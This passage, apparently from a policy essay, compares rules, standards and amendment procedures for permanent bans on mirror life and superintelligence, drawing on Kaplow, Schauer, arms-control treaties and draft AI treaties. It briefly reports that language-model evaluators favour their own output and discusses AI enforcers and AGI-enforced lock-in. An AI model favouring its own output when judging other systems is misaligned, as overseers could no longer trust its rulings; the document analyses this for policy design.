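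Permitted research also makes it easier to get from lawful work to a mirror bacterium. Suppose that making one would cost $500 million today and that lawful work on enzymes, drugs and ordinary synthetic cells halves the cost every three years. It would cost about $16 million after 15 years and $500,000 after 30. Many more people could then afford to break the law, even if its definition of prohibited research stayed just as precise.

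Two laboratories could also evade a ban by each making half of a mirror genome, since neither would have the forbidden set. This is another instance of the closure problem. Adamala and colleagues partly anticipate evasion by including any "equivalent set" of genes or proteins sufficient for a mirror cell. But nobody has built such a cell, so experts would have to guess which sets are sufficient, and lawmakers would need to specify when collections in different laboratories count as one.

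The American policy has a similar weakness. Besides forbidding some research, it requires independent review of federally funded projects that could "potentially" have one of the listed outcomes. It defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose a route to a mirror cell has eight stages, and a different group applies for funding for each. Only the last project or two would have a non-trivial chance of creating an organism, so the others might need no review. The word "seeks" would cover an early project whose leader admitted that final aim, but not one whose leader wanted to make drugs and published results that somebody else used to pursue a mirror cell.

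Scientists may not know which kind of project they are working on. In the same issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, a University of Minnesota geneticist who had worked towards mirror cells writes that she concentrated on one part of the problem and lacked the training to judge its ecological or medical consequences. She turned against the work only after other people showed her the evidence. The American policy of asking researchers to certify that their own work is safe would not have helped her much.

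Monitoring purchases could provide better evidence. Few laboratories now have a reason to buy large amounts of mirror DNA components, so an unusual order should stand out. If mirror drugs succeed, many factories will buy the same components, and a dangerous order will no longer stand out. The enforcer would then have to ask what each buyer wanted the components for.

Computers are another shared tool. The American policy doesn't forbid purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The hypothetical biology model could therefore help design parts of a mirror cell without breaking the funding rule, which would apply only when somebody proposed to make them. *The Economist* has called for limits on AI systems that could help with such research, according to KZ24.news. Those limits would have to distinguish help with a mirror cell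 from help with a mirror drug, and they couldn't rely on handedness to do so, because both use the same molecules.

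## Fixed rules or the enforcer's judgement

The American funding policy on mirror life relies on experts to judge whether a project has a "non-trivial" likelihood of creating a mirror organism, and two panels could disagree about the same project. A list of forbidden molecules would have been easier to apply, but also easier to evade. Anyone drafting a permanent ban faces the same choice between a rule fixed in advance and a standard left to judgement in each case.

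### What rules and standards cost

The best-known economic comparison of rules and standards, Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, with its content set before anybody drives, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which gets its content when a court later decides whether a particular speed was reasonable. Rules therefore cost more to write, because drafters have to settle questions in advance, including some that never come up, while standards cost more to apply, because enforcers and legal advisers have to work out an answer each time.

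Kaplow separates the level of detail from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be one number or a hundred pages of tables, and a standard can be one adjective or a list of ten factors. Some of the poor fit that people blame on rules comes from the rules being too simple, and a more detailed rule would fit better but cost more.

Rules also become obsolete, and rewriting them costs money. Suppose that a rule costs 100 units to write, that drafters must rewrite it every T years, and that applying it costs 1 unit per case. A standard costs 5 units per case, and over a long period its one-off drafting cost is small enough to ignore. With n cases a year, the yearly costs are:

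rule: 100/T + n

standard: 5n

The rule is cheaper when 100/T is less than 4n, which means when n is greater than 25/T.

| The rule lasts | It is cheaper than the standard above |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 300 cases a year |
| 1 year | 25 cases a year |
| 10 years | 2.5 cases a year |
| 100 years | One case every four years |

The American limit on the link speed of exported chips worked for about a month, so on these figures it would have been worth writing only if it had applied to 300 cases a year. A rule that nobody ever rewrites looks inexpensive only because the table leaves out the cost of applying it after it becomes obsolete.

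*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses Kaplow's analysis to argue for standards in copyright disputes over AI training. It points out that courts often rely on standards when the risks of a new technology are uncertain, but concedes that judges lack technical expertise and may have to defer to outside technical guidelines. A standard for AI could therefore take its content from rules written outside the courts.

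A standard has another drawback when a ban is meant to prevent catastrophes. If the enforcer decides what the standard prohibits only after people act, the decision may come after a catastrophe. To prevent one, the enforcer has to apply the standard to plans and unfinished systems, when there is less evidence to judge.

### Adding the cost of mistakes

Rules and standards both produce wrong decisions. Suppose there are 100 cases a year and drafters rewrite the rule every two years. The rule forbids ten harmless systems a year and the standard forbids four, and each of these mistakes causes a loss of 10 units. A catastrophe that the law fails to prevent causes a loss of a million units. The probabilities in the table are invented.

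| Expected yearly cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and applying the law | 150 | 500 |
| Harmless systems forbidden | 100 | 40 |
| Catastrophe missed | 1,000 (a chance of 1 in 1,000) | 500 (a chance of 1 in 2,000) |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,040 |

Without the catastrophe, the rule has the lower total, at 250 units against 540 for the standard. When the catastrophe is included, the standard has the lower total. But if the people applying the standard were open to lobbying and missed a catastrophe with a chance of 1 in 500, the standard's total would rise to 2,540 and the rule would again be the better choice.

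The rule's 290-unit advantage in ordinary costs would disappear if the yearly chance of catastrophe were just 290 in a million higher under the rule, or about 1 in 3,400. Nobody could measure a difference that small, particularly for an event that has never happened. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, a tenth of that difference would be enough. Kaplow's comparison is therefore useful for choosing how to run a licensing office, but it can't settle how to word a ban meant to prevent extinction.

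Averages are also misleading here, because a society that suffers a terminal catastrophe has no later years in which to make up the loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year amounts to about 18 per cent over two centuries, and 1 in 2,000 to about 10 per cent. Those figures assume that the law works equally well throughout, but an obsolete rule would become less effective over time.

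### Following a rule when it gives the wrong answer

There is a case for following a rule even when the enforcer can see that it has failed to serve its purpose. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalisation, one that gives people a reason to act even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road. An official who made an exception for each of them would be treating the age limit as a rule of thumb.

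Schauer argues that officials make mistakes about when to make exceptions. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. If following a rule blindly produces fewer mistakes than letting officials correct it, an official who overrides the rule may well be right in the case at hand and still be using the worse procedure. The designers of an institution may reasonably deny officials the power to override rules because people tend to underestimate how often they are wrong.

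The rule is better on these numbers only if the mistakes are about equally bad. Schauer allows for this in a footnote by comparing expected harm, which depends on both the frequency and the severity of the mistakes. Six mistakes that include one missed superintelligence would be far worse than ten that each kept a useful product off the market.

Schauer's other argument concerns power. A police officer wants to tap a suspect's telephone without a court order, in a case that none of the law's exceptions covers. Even if the tap were the best thing to do, Schauer would be reluctant to let the officer do it, because the officer's job is to apply the list of exceptions and adding to it is someone else's. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules more generally as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. This is a strong argument for rules in a permanent ban, where the enforcer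 may have no rival and people could find it hard to take back any power it assumed.

An enforcer can correct a rule by narrowing or widening it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule narrows it by admitting a guide dog and widens it by turning away a bear. Schauer suggests that widening seems to assert more authority, but he warns that this impression depends on which errors one thinks are worse. For a ban on mass killing, wrongly allowing an act is worse than wrongly forbidding one, so there is more reason to let the enforcer widen the ban than to let it grant exemptions.

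According to Schauer, courts usually take a middle position. They follow a rule unless they have "a reason of great strength" not to, and they look only briefly at the reasons for an exception. A permanent enforcer could do the same, but a brief look is most likely to miss a danger that nobody foresaw, which is the kind an old rule fails to cover.

### Fair warning and the British draft

Letting the enforcer widen a ban conflicts with the basic criminal law principle that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before they do it. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that courts should not punish anyone under a law too unclear to give this warning. Vague laws also let officials choose whom to prosecute.

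The US Supreme Court applied the principle to risk in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). It struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The court did not object to asking whether a defendant's actual conduct had been risky.

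The test in ControlAI's draft is whether there was a "substantial risk" that a person's activities could develop an ASI. It applies to what the person actually did, so it resembles the kind of test the American court accepted. But a jury would still have to imagine a superintelligence and guess how close the accused had come to developing one, in a case where the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

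Ministers could supply some of the missing precision. Under section 13, they must make regulations on precautions such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, and a developer could check whether it had complied. But breaking these regulations is punishable only by a fine, and ministers would also set its maximum. The life sentence applies to the broader offences, which are defined by words such as "reckless", "material" and "substantial extent". Fair warning would be better served by attaching the heaviest penalties to the clearest rules.

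A developer that takes every official precaution isn't safe either, because the draft doesn't make compliance a defence to a charge of recklessness.

Leaving the content to regulations also affects who decides what is criminal. Most regulations under the draft would take effect unless Parliament voted against them. Adding a precursor skill would need Parliament's approval. The drafters probably meant to require the same for adding a precursor accelerant, which is a kind of objective, such as automated AI research, that section 14 forbids people to pursue. But the clause requiring approval refers to itself instead of to the power to add an accelerant. Read literally, the draft would let a minister create an offence punishable by life imprisonment without a vote. Another wrong cross-reference attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to the minister's own duty to review them. A court would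 probably correct both errors, but an enforcer that followed only the words would apply them as written.

Supporters could reply that people should stay well away from the boundary of superintelligence, and that uncertainty encourages them to. This has some force, but uncertainty mostly deters careful people. It might lead a vaccine company with good lawyers to abandon useful work, but it would not stop someone who expects never to be caught.

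A better answer is to separate stopping an activity from punishing it. Under ControlAI's draft, a minister can issue an emergency direction based on a vague test, whether a skill is "approaching" a dangerous level, but must name the activity and give the grounds and evidence. The developer then commits an offence only by disobeying the direction without a reasonable excuse, so it is warned before it can be punished. The maximum sentence is two years. This arrangement could give enforcers wide discretion to halt a project but very little to imprison people for having started it.

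### Mixed designs

Most workable laws combine rules and standards. One way to compare the combinations is to apply them to a hypothetical general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the 10²⁴ limit in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty. The model has some ability to break into computers.

One option is to combine a *bright line* with a standard. Everything above the line is illegal, and the enforcer may also stop anything below it that proves dangerous. The treaty works this way for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The agency could therefore stop the borderline model because of its hacking skill, but the developer would have little idea how much skill counts as "worrisome".

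Under a *rebuttable presumption*, crossing a line settles the matter unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary. Schauer quotes a general formula from the philosopher Edna Ullman-Margalit: given one fact, proceed as if another were true until there is sufficient reason to believe it isn't. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP works this way, but the treaty's presumption that large unauthorised runs aim at superintelligence includes no exception for contrary evidence. ControlAI's draft expressly allows such evidence to rebut one presumption but has no similar wording for another, about substantial risk. Courts would have to decide whether the difference was deliberate.

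Presumptions matter because evidence about AI is often inconclusive. If neither side can show whether the borderline model is dangerous, whoever has the burden of proof loses. A presumption set at 5 × 10²³ FLOP would put that burden on the developer, while a standard alone would normally leave it with the enforcer.

A *safe harbour* describes conduct that is guaranteed to be treated as legal. The treaty comes close to one by allowing runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval, although its ban on superintelligence still applies to them. ControlAI's draft would require a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, open to people who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. A laboratory that had taken those measures could then report that its model had unexpectedly learned to design weapons without facing ruinous penalties. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours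 for outside evaluators. A strict ban would need these because evaluators draw out forbidden skills as part of their work.

Safe harbours based on computation become outdated just as other computing limits do, and they legally commit the state to exempting the more dangerous models that people later build within those limits. A permanent safe harbour should instead cover only systems whose capabilities stay harmless, such as those that can only forecast the weather.

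Developers can also ask for an *advance ruling*, a binding decision on a project they have described but not yet started. The treaty's advance reports lead to something similar, and the agency approves in advance a set of small changes that developers may make during training. A ruling gives developers fair warning even when the underlying test is vague. It binds only if the description is true, so the enforcer has to check that the developer built what it described.

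| Design | Result for the borderline model |
|---|---|
| Bright line at 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal |
| The same line with a standard behind it | Legal unless the enforcer shows that it is too dangerous |
| Presumption above 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Illegal unless the developer shows that it is safe |
| Safe harbour below 10²² FLOP, with a standard above | No promise of legality, so the standard decides |
| Advance ruling | Whatever the enforcer decides before training |

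For a catastrophic danger, the best approach is probably to combine a bright line that nobody can waive, a presumption of prohibition that starts at a lower threshold, and advance rulings on projects that fall between the two. The bright line limits the enforcer's power to make exceptions, and the presumption covers some of the dangers that the line misses. This combination would cost more than a rule or a standard alone, but preventing a catastrophe matters far more than a small saving in administration.

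### When the enforcer is an AI

An AI enforcer could make judgement much cheaper. If it cut the cost of applying a standard from 5 units to 1.1 while a rule still cost 1, the rule would be cheaper only above 1,000/T cases a year, forty times the earlier threshold of 25/T. But AI could also make rules cheaper to write. If it cut every cost to a tenth, the break-even point would stay at 25/T.

The greater hope is that AI could tell people whether an action is allowed before they take it. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted this in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, an article cited in *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of legal judgement. They expected lawmakers to state a broad aim and machines to turn it into specific instructions for each person's circumstances. A developer could submit a training plan and get a ruling within minutes. If the AI's answers were consistent,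 the ban would be as flexible as a standard and as clear as a rule.

Early tests were discouraging. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 questions from real cases, each giving the facts and both parties' arguments and asking which party should win. They put each question repeatedly to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. All three sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

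These were hard cases on which human judges would also disagree, and the models are now several generations old. But disputes at the edge of a ban would be hard too. If an AI enforcer wrongly approved a borderline project one time in ten, a developer who could submit the same application twenty times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval. The enforcer could prevent this by treating its first ruling as final or by taking the majority of many answers.

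Taking a majority doesn't help if the answers depend on how somebody words the question, because all the answers may shift together. A developer's lawyers would try many descriptions of a project and submit the one that the enforcer judged most favourably. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a range of newer models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms, using questions and human judgements from earlier research. It found that the models were still unstable and urged caution about using them to interpret law, as the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had after earlier experiments. It also describes an objection by Waldon and colleagues that even a perfectly consistent model may not reflect how people understand a word.

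Better drafting can reduce the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined how a panel of interpreters applied written principles for AI behaviour to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to revise ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, much as an agency refines its regulations. The second was to give the interpreters instructions for reading the unchanged rules, like the canons that guide judges. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

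Drafters could use this method to test a proposed ban on many models and rewrite any wording the models interpret differently before the ban becomes permanent. But the method finds ambiguity only in the scenarios that researchers supply, so it may miss ambiguity in cases nobody has imagined yet. The models could also all interpret the ban in the same unintended way.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise when a rule applies to a new situation. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models may now be able to pick out the relevant features of unfamiliar cases, which sceptics used to argue machines would miss. It presents its results as evidence against the idea that models merely repeat memorised answers, and concludes that judgements about rule violations needn't be worse because a machine makes them. A model with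 this ability can still be inconsistent, as many good human judges are.

An enforcer must also apply many clauses without contradicting itself. It shouldn't count a thousand cooperating copies as one system under one clause and as a thousand under another just because the questions arrived on different days. Researchers were still working on this problem in November 2026, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. It cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. This bias would be a problem in an AI that had to decide which other AIs may exist.

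Engineers could make an AI enforcer more predictable by fixing its weights and standardising the form of applications. They would then have to decide whether ever to replace it, because a better model might apply the same text differently and so change the ban without an amendment. A fixed model would also repeat any mistake in every similar case, and an appeal to another copy would probably get the same answer. Human judges disagree, which is unfair to some defendants but makes errors easier to notice.

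Quick, free rulings also let developers work out where the limit is. If legality depends on one quantity, each ruling can halve the range in which the limit must lie, so twenty rulings would locate it to within a millionth of the original range. The developer could then design a product to fall just within the limit, as Nvidia did with the published limits on chips. The enforcer should therefore ration its rulings and require evidence of a real project.

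On present evidence, AI strengthens the case for expanding advance rulings more than the case for replacing rules with standards. Schauer's argument about power also becomes stronger when the enforcer is more capable than the people who appointed it. Those people can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but they may be unable to check the enforcer's judgement that a system poses an "unreasonable risk". If they can't tell a good judgement from a bad one, they also can't tell whether the enforcer is staying within its remit.

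### The biology model under a rule, a standard and a mixed design

An inspector could establish in minutes that the hypothetical biology model is legal under a rule that forbids only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The model would be legal even if it could design a plague, because the rule limits only compute.

Under a standard that forbids AI that poses "an unreasonable risk of mass killing", the enforcer would have to weigh a model's possible weapons skill against the value of its vaccine work and the quality of the developer's security. Reasonable enforcers might disagree about whether to forbid the model or allow it with restrictions on who could use it, so the developer couldn't be sure of the decision before spending money on the model.

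A mixed design could keep the computing limits and also presume that any biology model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and connected to laboratory tools is illegal. The developer could rebut this by showing that, if a thousand copies each made one attempt at a forbidden design task, the chance of at least one succeeding would be no more than 1 per cent. That requires a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 or less per attempt. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success. If the true rate were the 0.5 per cent assumed earlier, they would probably see a success within the first few hundred attempts, and the model would remain illegal until the developer removed the skill.

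## Updating the definition without reopening the ban

However drafters mix rules and judgement, the ban will contain numbers and lists that somebody later has to change. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty lets its agency change the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs, which it will need to do as methods improve. But the agency could also use that power to undo the ban by raising the limit to 10³⁰ FLOP, which no company would come near. Lowering it to 10¹⁵ would extend a ban meant for superintelligence to programs as small as a student's spam filter, since a laptop doing a trillion operations a second would reach that limit in 17 minutes.

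Broad definitions increase the second danger. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. The high computing limits now protect such programs, so each reduction in the limits would expose more of them.

A text that nobody can change is safe from both abuses, but it goes out of date. Two arms control treaties show how governments handle fixed wording after the technology changes.

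### Missile defence and "other physical principles"

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build national defences against each other's missiles. Article II defined a missile defence system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying such systems in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers.

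The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, so they added Agreed Statement D. If either side created systems "based on other physical principles", specific limitations on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop space-based lasers, announced a new, broad reading of the treaty. It argued that Article II covered only the three components that existed in 1972, because the parties would not have needed Statement D if the article had already covered lasers. Under this reading, developing and testing a laser in space was legal, and only deployment had to wait for an agreement.

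Defenders of the older, narrow reading replied that the word "currently" showed the listed components were examples. On that reading, Article V banned a space laser because it would counter missiles. Statement D still had a purpose, because the treaty allowed each side a few fixed defences on land and the statement dealt with lasers at those sites.

The narrow reading seems better, since it gives a purpose to both "currently" and Statement D. But the administration needed only a defensible argument for the broad reading. It said it would keep its programme within the narrow reading for the time being. The Senate spent years contesting the broad reading, and the Clinton administration dropped it in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

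These drafters had foreseen the new technology and written a clause for it, but that clause became the main evidence for the loophole. It was weak because it called for an agreement without stating plainly what either side could do until they reached one. A ban on AI that provides for "new paradigms" should therefore specify whether they are forbidden or permitted until the parties decide otherwise.

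### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) but doesn't define an explosion. People call it a "zero yield" treaty, although neither word appears in the text (Dorsey, *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, 2010). A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

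Physics offers a fairly clear line. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction is subcritical and dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues steadily, as in a power station. If k is above 1, it grows, and a bomb needs it to grow very fast. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, meaning a k of at least 1.

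That understanding exists outside the treaty's text and needs exceptions. Reactors also sustain chain reactions, and the National Academy of Sciences (2002) records a separate understanding that the treaty doesn't cover them. The Academy also records that subcritical experiments are legal because they produce no nuclear yield. Even "zero" needs interpretation, though, because these experiments can release a tiny amount of fission energy.

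In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using a method that muffles the seismic signal. China denied this. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it found nothing consistent with a test that day. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, then cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors can't visit the site at short notice to check, because the treaty has not entered into force.

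Experts disagree about whether the missing definition is part of the problem. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), thinks China and Russia may read the treaty as permitting small chain reactions. During an earlier round of accusations in 2019, the Arms Control Association rejected the idea that countries read the treaty differently, since all five states had publicly affirmed that the ban covers every yield.

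DiNanno's own accusation supports the association. He said that China hid its tests because it recognised that they violated its commitments, which implies that both governments understand the words the same way and disagree about the facts. But public statements are easier to abandon than a definition in the text. Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it kept to "zero means zero" while rivals conducted tests it couldn't detect. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". If several states began conducting very small tests and called them permissible, they would loosen the ban without amending its text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

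Technology has also made the treaty's definition less restrictive in practice. Evans notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?* that the treaty doesn't cover subcritical tests or computer simulations. The United States now uses both to maintain its weapons, and a state with good enough computers has less need for the explosions the treaty still bans.

A technical definition might not have helped. The US government told the Senate in 1997 that it had thought one unnecessary and probably problematic. A published value of k would have settled what the word means, but it would also have given weapons designers a limit to work up to. Outsiders could not have checked whether the designers had exceeded it.

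### Who may change what

Most lasting treaties avoid this trouble by putting the technical content in a part that members can change more easily than the rest. Drafters then have to decide who votes on a change, how quickly it takes effect, and what the easier procedure can't be used to change.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is probably the most successful example. It originally required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made both changes by *adjustment*, a procedure for changing the cuts in chemicals already on the protocol's lists. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include majorities of both developing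 and developed countries. After six months, it binds every member, including those that voted against it.

Members can't add a new chemical this way. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they had to negotiate one to control HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. A state that joins the protocol therefore knows which chemicals it might have to give up, though not how soon. This division works less well for AI, where the next danger may come from a method that isn't on any list.

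The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its schedules of chemicals much easier to change than its main articles. If the executive council recommends a change to the schedules, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An amendment to the main articles fails if a single member votes against it.

Listing the Novichok nerve agents under this procedure took 20 months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change in October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack. The council recommended it in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the conference, which adopted it by consensus that November. It took effect in June 2020. The delay was tolerable only because the convention's general purpose criterion already forbade Novichoks as weapons.

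Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and so which models carry extra duties, without new legislation. It does this by adopting a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* praises this arrangement for its speed. The Act gives the Commission no such power over its list of prohibited AI practices, and under the EU's founding treaties, a delegated act can't alter the essential elements of a law.

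The two draft agreements on superintelligence allow more changes. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may change definitions and thresholds, but any member of the executive council can veto a change. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, which together can also amend any article. Other states may only make recommendations.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. That is true when only one government is under pressure, but the two governments with the largest AI industries may come under the same pressure at the same time, and nobody else could stop them from relaxing the ban until it prohibited almost nothing. Either government could also veto a lower, stricter limit that the other considered urgent.

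Under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, if the 15-member council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six states could raise the training limit for the whole world. Letting one medical project exceed the existing limit takes a two-thirds vote, so it would be harder than raising the limit enough to abolish it in practice.

| Procedure | Who decides | How fast | What it can't change |
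|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds of members voting, with majorities in both groups of countries | Six months after notification | Which chemicals the protocol covers |
| Chemical weapons schedules | The council, if no member objects; otherwise the conference | 20 months for the Novichoks | The prohibition and the definition of a chemical weapon |
| EU computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | About three months | Prohibited practices |
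| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | At once in an emergency | The purposes of the articles and the structure of government |
| *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | A majority of the council | At once in an emergency | The purposes of the articles and the voting rules |

In both drafts, the agency head's thirty-day emergency power applies wherever inaction poses a security risk, and it can be used to loosen the limit as well as tighten it. A director who believed that a larger model was urgently needed for defence could raise the limit for thirty days, which is long enough to train one.

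The last column matters most in a permanent ban. The treaty lets a majority change "specific definitions", such as those relevant to Articles IV to X, but the words "such as" make it unclear whether a majority could also change the definition of superintelligence in Article II. A drafter should explicitly exclude at least three things from the quick procedure: the central prohibition, the definition of what it prohibits, and the procedure itself. Otherwise, a majority could first relax the voting rules and then use the new rules to relax everything else.

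### Limits that can only tighten

One way to stop officials from gutting a ban through amendments is to let them tighten it but never loosen it. Under American law, for example, the Energy Department may not amend an appliance efficiency standard to allow greater energy use. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration published a strict standard for air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it couldn't.

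Congress can still repeal the law if the early limit was a mistake, but nobody could repeal a permanent ban, and the early limits for AI are guesses. MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and suggests that the evidence could improve. If a halt stopped progress in methods and data, researchers might be able to predict what a given amount of computation can produce, which they can't do while both keep changing. They might then find that the first limit was needlessly strict.

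A subtler fault of a one-way rule is that it gets stricter even when the danger stays the same. Suppose a panel estimates the highest safe limit every three years for a century, 33 times in all, and the true limit never changes. The estimates follow a bell curve around the true limit on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Each estimate is therefore as likely to be too high as too low, and about one in 44 is more than ten times too high. Under a two-way rule, each new estimate becomes the limit. Under a one-way rule, a new estimate becomes the limit only if it is lower than the current one, so the limit is always the lowest estimate so far. A third rule sets the limit at the lowest of the last three estimates, so it rises only after three consecutive estimates above the current limit.

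| Rule | Typical limit after a century, compared with the safe level | Chance that the limit was ever more than ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | About right | 53% |
| One-way | One-eleventh | 2% |
| Lowest of the last three estimates | Two-fifths | 2% |

The two-way rule is about right on average but more likely than not to be dangerously lax at some point. The one-way rule avoids that, but its limit keeps shrinking because it preserves every overcautious estimate and discards the corrections. The third rule is nearly as safe, and its limit doesn't shrink over time.

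These figures depend on the panels making independent mistakes. Three panels that used the same faulty test, or answered to the same lobby, would be little more reliable than one. The example also leaves out progress in methods. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between reviews, so the agency would need a quicker way to tighten the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less computation than earlier models. The draft agreements provide for similar reviews of declared models, but an illicit developer with a better method wouldn't declare its model.

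It isn't always clear whether a change tightens a ban. Strictly, it does so only if everything forbidden before stays forbidden. Lowering a numerical limit meets this condition, but replacing one measure with another usually doesn't. When the United States stopped rating computers in MTOPS and adopted a new unit, some machines moved up in the ranking and others moved down. A rule that allowed only tightening would have blocked the change or forced officials to keep the old limit alongside the new one. After several such changes, the law would forbid anything that exceeded any limit it had ever contained, including limits low enough to cover an ordinary laptop.

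A ban that can be tightened must therefore also protect ordinary activities. The text could list activities that no technical change to the definition may forbid, such as weather forecasting and medical record-keeping, provided that the systems used can do nothing else. The ban also needs a rule for systems that were legal when they were built. If a council lowered the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, it would have to decide whether the developer of the hypothetical biology model, which took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, could keep using it.

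### Preserving what the drafters meant

Some of this machinery would be unnecessary if the enforcer knew what the drafters had intended and could apply it to new technology. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make this possible for an extremely long time.

1. Digital information can last almost indefinitely if an institution keeps several copies and repairs any that change.
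2. An institution could store more than a text. It could keep AI systems, or perhaps emulations of human brains, that understand in detail what the founders wanted.
3. Such systems could also carry out the founders' wishes. They need not die, retire or gradually change their minds as officials do, and the institution could check each one against a stored original.
4. If the institution were powerful enough that no rival could overthrow it, it could continue for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

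The argument assumes that engineers have learned to make AI systems pursue intended goals, and it concerns what would be feasible, not what would be good. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that it describes as fairly likely within our lifetimes and that could have extremely long-lasting effects.

The first step is the most secure. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of a file and compares them every year, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks. The institution can repair damaged copies from the majority unless at least six are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about 462 × (1/1,000)⁶, or once in two thousand trillion years. The calculation fails if one cause can damage all the copies together, and copying preserves a vague or mistaken text just as well as a good one.

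The second step is the most important, and it would solve some real problems. If an enforcer could have asked the drafters of the 2023 chip rules whether they meant to permit a chip designed to fall 1 per cent below their threshold, they would presumably have said no. A stored intention is useful against deliberate evasion because an evader usually exploits a gap between the drafters' wording and their clear purpose.

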